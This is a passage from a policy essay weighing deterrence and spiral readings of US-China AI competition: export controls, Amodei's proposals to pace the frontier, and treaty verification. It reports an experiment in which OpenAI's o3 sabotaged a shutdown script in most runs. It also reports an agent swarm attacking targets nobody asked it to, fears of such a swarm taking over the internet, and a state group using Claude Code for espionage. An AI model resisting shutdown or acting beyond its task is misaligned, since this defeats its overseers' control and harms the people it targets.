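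They conclude that the United States should use its control of the inputs to AI while it lasts, by denying China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and by pressing its allies to do the same. They also conclude that it should develop AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that these advantages will last five to ten years.

Most of this argument is about power. It does not depend on the claim that restraint would make China bolder, because China could use a slowdown to catch up without seeing it as weakness. The argument comes closest to that claim in its account of Germany after the First World War, which kept breaking the Treaty of Versailles because nobody punished it.

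Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing on enforcement. They say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but their own policy requires governments to know where the chips are and who is using them. They admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If governments learned to trace chips well enough to stop this, they could use some of the same methods to check a treaty. Checking a treaty would still be harder, because inspectors would need permission to enter Chinese data centres, whereas an exporter can refuse to ship a chip.

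It is also hard to say what Chinese behaviour would count against their reading. They treat China's proposals for AI rules as a trap, and they would presumably have treated a refusal to discuss rules as a sign of bad faith. Jervis had this problem in mind when he advised people to decide in advance what behaviour would prove them wrong.

### A slowdown that keeps the American lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares much of this view of China but wants AI to develop more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which showed that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm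 might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not propose to stop training models altogether.

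But the essay also asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It says democracies should slow down only as much as their lead allows. A passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

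Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If Sacks was right that the United States led China by six to nine months, American companies could not give up that much time on their own without falling behind. Most of the extra time would depend on China agreeing to slow down too, and the chip restrictions make that agreement harder to get.

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the essay by complaining about fearmongering. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to Stan. The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", Castillo and Chan reported. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, objected more carefully that rules for AI should not lock in one country's advantage. Chen (2026) quotes him at length in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China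 risk fragmenting global governance*.

The Commerce Ministry seems to have seen the other side as more coordinated than it is, a mistake Jervis found common. As Stan points out, it treated an essay by one executive, Amodei, as though it were White House policy. Yet the White House disagreed with both halves of the essay. Trump played down calls for a slowdown the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and his government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which Amodei wanted to prevent.

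Zhang writes that many Chinese readers find it hard to believe Amodei means what he says. At a conference in Seoul that summer, a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years was baffled to hear that Amodei simply thought democracies should dominate such a powerful technology. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a business motive or a coordinated plan against China. Engineers, who used to regard American researchers as colleagues with similar hopes, have begun to conclude that hatred of China drives the Americans. These engineers do not make Chinese policy, but they build the models and were among the people most open to cooperating on safety.

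#### Could the United States slow down further?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that Americans measure their lead the wrong way. A research lead of a few months could suddenly disappear if China stole or distilled a model. The more durable advantage, it says, is in computing power, where the United States leads by about nine to one. Parrack would limit the computing power companies use for research but let them keep deploying AI widely.

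Suppose China has one unit of computing power to the United States' nine and uses half a unit for research. If the United States uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that Americans do the research only once. If four competing companies each used half a unit, the United States would have seven units left, and the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

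If this is right, American companies could slow down more than Amodei's limit suggests without endangering the country, which would make their first offer more convincing. But this holds only while the chip gap lasts, and Beijing sees the controls that maintain the gap as the main obstacle to cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained the Chinese side to Castillo and Chan by asking, if Washington wants help with safety while limiting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

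Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States should not stop while China continues, but objects that "a lead in AI" is too vague to justify so much alarm. A country could have the best model while its rival had more factories, better robots or stronger cyber defences. The essay also does not discuss how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Beijing might conclude that it had limited time to act against Taiwan. Bauschard's objection that Amodei assumes AI would obey China but might escape everyone else is weaker, because the quoted passage explicitly mentions the danger that Chinese projects would lose control.

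By December Amodei had published a second essay, which proposes principles for legislation, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Is the United States racing alone?

Rendall and colleagues make the case for the spiral model. They see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded early work on nuclear weapons. They warn that if American leaders keep describing a race, China may feel it has to join one.

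Rendall and colleagues draw on *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), a chapter in which the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues add that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups that knew more than the public and stood to gain from competition inflated foreign threats.

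Companies in the industry have conflicting interests, though. Nvidia earns money by selling to China, so it has reason to play down the danger. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out to the Global Times, and would gain if the United States restricted them. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but not to reject them.

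Rendall and colleagues also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made a version of Amodei's argument in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later use some of it to work on safety. They reply that a lead helps safety only if somebody chooses to use it that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. They add that China might attack before the United States could finish, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

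They propose something more modest than a treaty. The United States could share what it learns about keeping AI under control, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even an expansionist state would want to share such research. Sharing it would therefore reveal little about American intentions, though it may still be worth doing.

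### What the facts say about both cases

The largest gap between the countries is in computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cited an analysis in May 2026 that put Huawei's total output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's for the year, with a forecast of 2 per cent for 2027. Parrack's overall gap of nine to one is narrower, probably partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Anthropic described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the quality of their models.

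Spending is harder to compare. The latest round of China's national chip fund has roughly $48 billion, about a tenth of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. But the fund is only one part of China's spending, and Dodge and Hochberg say that Stargate has so far spent much less than promised. The two figures also don't measure what either country spends on superintelligence.

Beijing's response to Washington's offer of chips is better evidence. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from relying on them, which supports the view that it cares more about becoming independent of American suppliers than about reaching superintelligence first.

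There are two reasons not to read too much into China's slower pace. China may have too few chips to race, or it may be willing to accept a slower start in exchange for a more secure supply later. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in December, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If so, the slower pace may reflect export controls more than China's own wishes.

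In 2017, well before Americans began to describe a race to superintelligence, China's government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal is compatible with ordinary industrial ambition. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 news report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence, so their description of China may not hold for long.

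Some of their evidence about secrecy is already out of date. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most of the world in April 2026, and in June the American government briefly barred all foreigners from using it. These steps make the contrast with the nuclear arms race less sharp, though neither amounts to a Manhattan Project.

#### Military use and espionage

The deterrence model has stronger support in evidence of China's military and cyber use of AI. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic's May paper says that the Chinese armed forces have bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and strengthen cyberattacks. An annex to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report covers Zhipu and the army's cyber force. Dodge and Hochberg write that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 to try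 to spy on about 30 organisations. The AI reportedly did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

Rendall and colleagues say little about any of this. Even if China had no interest in superintelligence, it could still use present-day AI to threaten Taiwan, so their main claim does not refute the charge that China is expansionist.

But military use does not prove expansionist aims either. Dodge and Hochberg also leave out what the United States does. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A senior CIA official has called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage. Chinese analysts could use these facts, and the Trump administration's stated wish for "global AI dominance", to make a deterrence-model case against the United States.

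#### Would China keep its promises?

Dodge and Hochberg base their prediction of cheating partly on trade, where they say China has enjoyed the benefits of agreements and used its power to avoid the obligations. A closer parallel is the September 2015 agreement between Xi Jinping and Barack Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies then appeared to fall, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. That record justifies strict verification, but it does not show that China would cheat on rules that inspectors could check and that China had its own reasons to want.

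Their choice of historical examples is selective too. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear example of cheating, but the same government carried out the INF Treaty, which had the inspections that the ban on biological weapons lacked. Their best reply is that AI is closer to biology than to missiles, because an inspector cannot easily tell a harmless use from a dangerous one.

#### What the race would be for

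Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, in 79 of 100 runs, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When told to allow the shutdown, it did so in 7 of 100. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing this experiment and the account of R1. They conclude that AI may need to be treated as an agent in its own right, but still recommend moving as quickly as possible. Their recommendation does not take into account the danger of losing control of AI, which Rendall and colleagues consider the worst of all.

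Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* questions whether leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage. It argues that progress will come from useful applications such as coding tools, and that Chinese companies can already build these, citing a Zhipu model that relied entirely on Chinese chips. If so, a country would lose little by being a few months behind, and could hold back without trusting its rival as much. But if AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei described in September, a small lead could matter a great deal.

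If Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, then faster American progress also speeds up China, and an American slowdown would slow China somewhat. People who accuse Chinese companies of distillation seldom draw this conclusion. A company that copies can catch up but will struggle to pull ahead, so there is less reason to fear that China would overtake a slower United States, at least until Chinese companies no longer needed American models.

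### A contest between companies

Companies, not governments, made most of the advances in this record. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Anthropic did not build Mythos on government orders. American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who saw no choice but to join the arms race, was talking about what other companies would do if DeepSeek slowed down. Much of this would happen even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another.

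Both models may therefore misdescribe the contest. In Richardson's equations, competition for customers belongs with a country's own reasons to build (*g* and *h*), not with its reaction to the other side. Neither reassuring nor threatening Beijing would slow a race between two companies in San Francisco. This is why Amodei's second step concerns coordination among companies within democracies. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government help, since the law does not normally allow competitors to agree to hold back.

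The US government controls which chips can be exported, and the Chinese government influences which ones Chinese companies buy. Both can also make a commercial product a matter of national security. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding a country's security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". American lawmakers have treated DeepSeek and Zhipu this way, and Chinese officials have treated Anthropic similarly.

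At this later stage, the spiral and deterrence models help to explain why Congress responded to a free download with bills and bans, and why China's Commerce Ministry answered a blog post as if it were a threat from a government. They are much less useful for explaining the advances themselves, such as why DeepSeek built R1.
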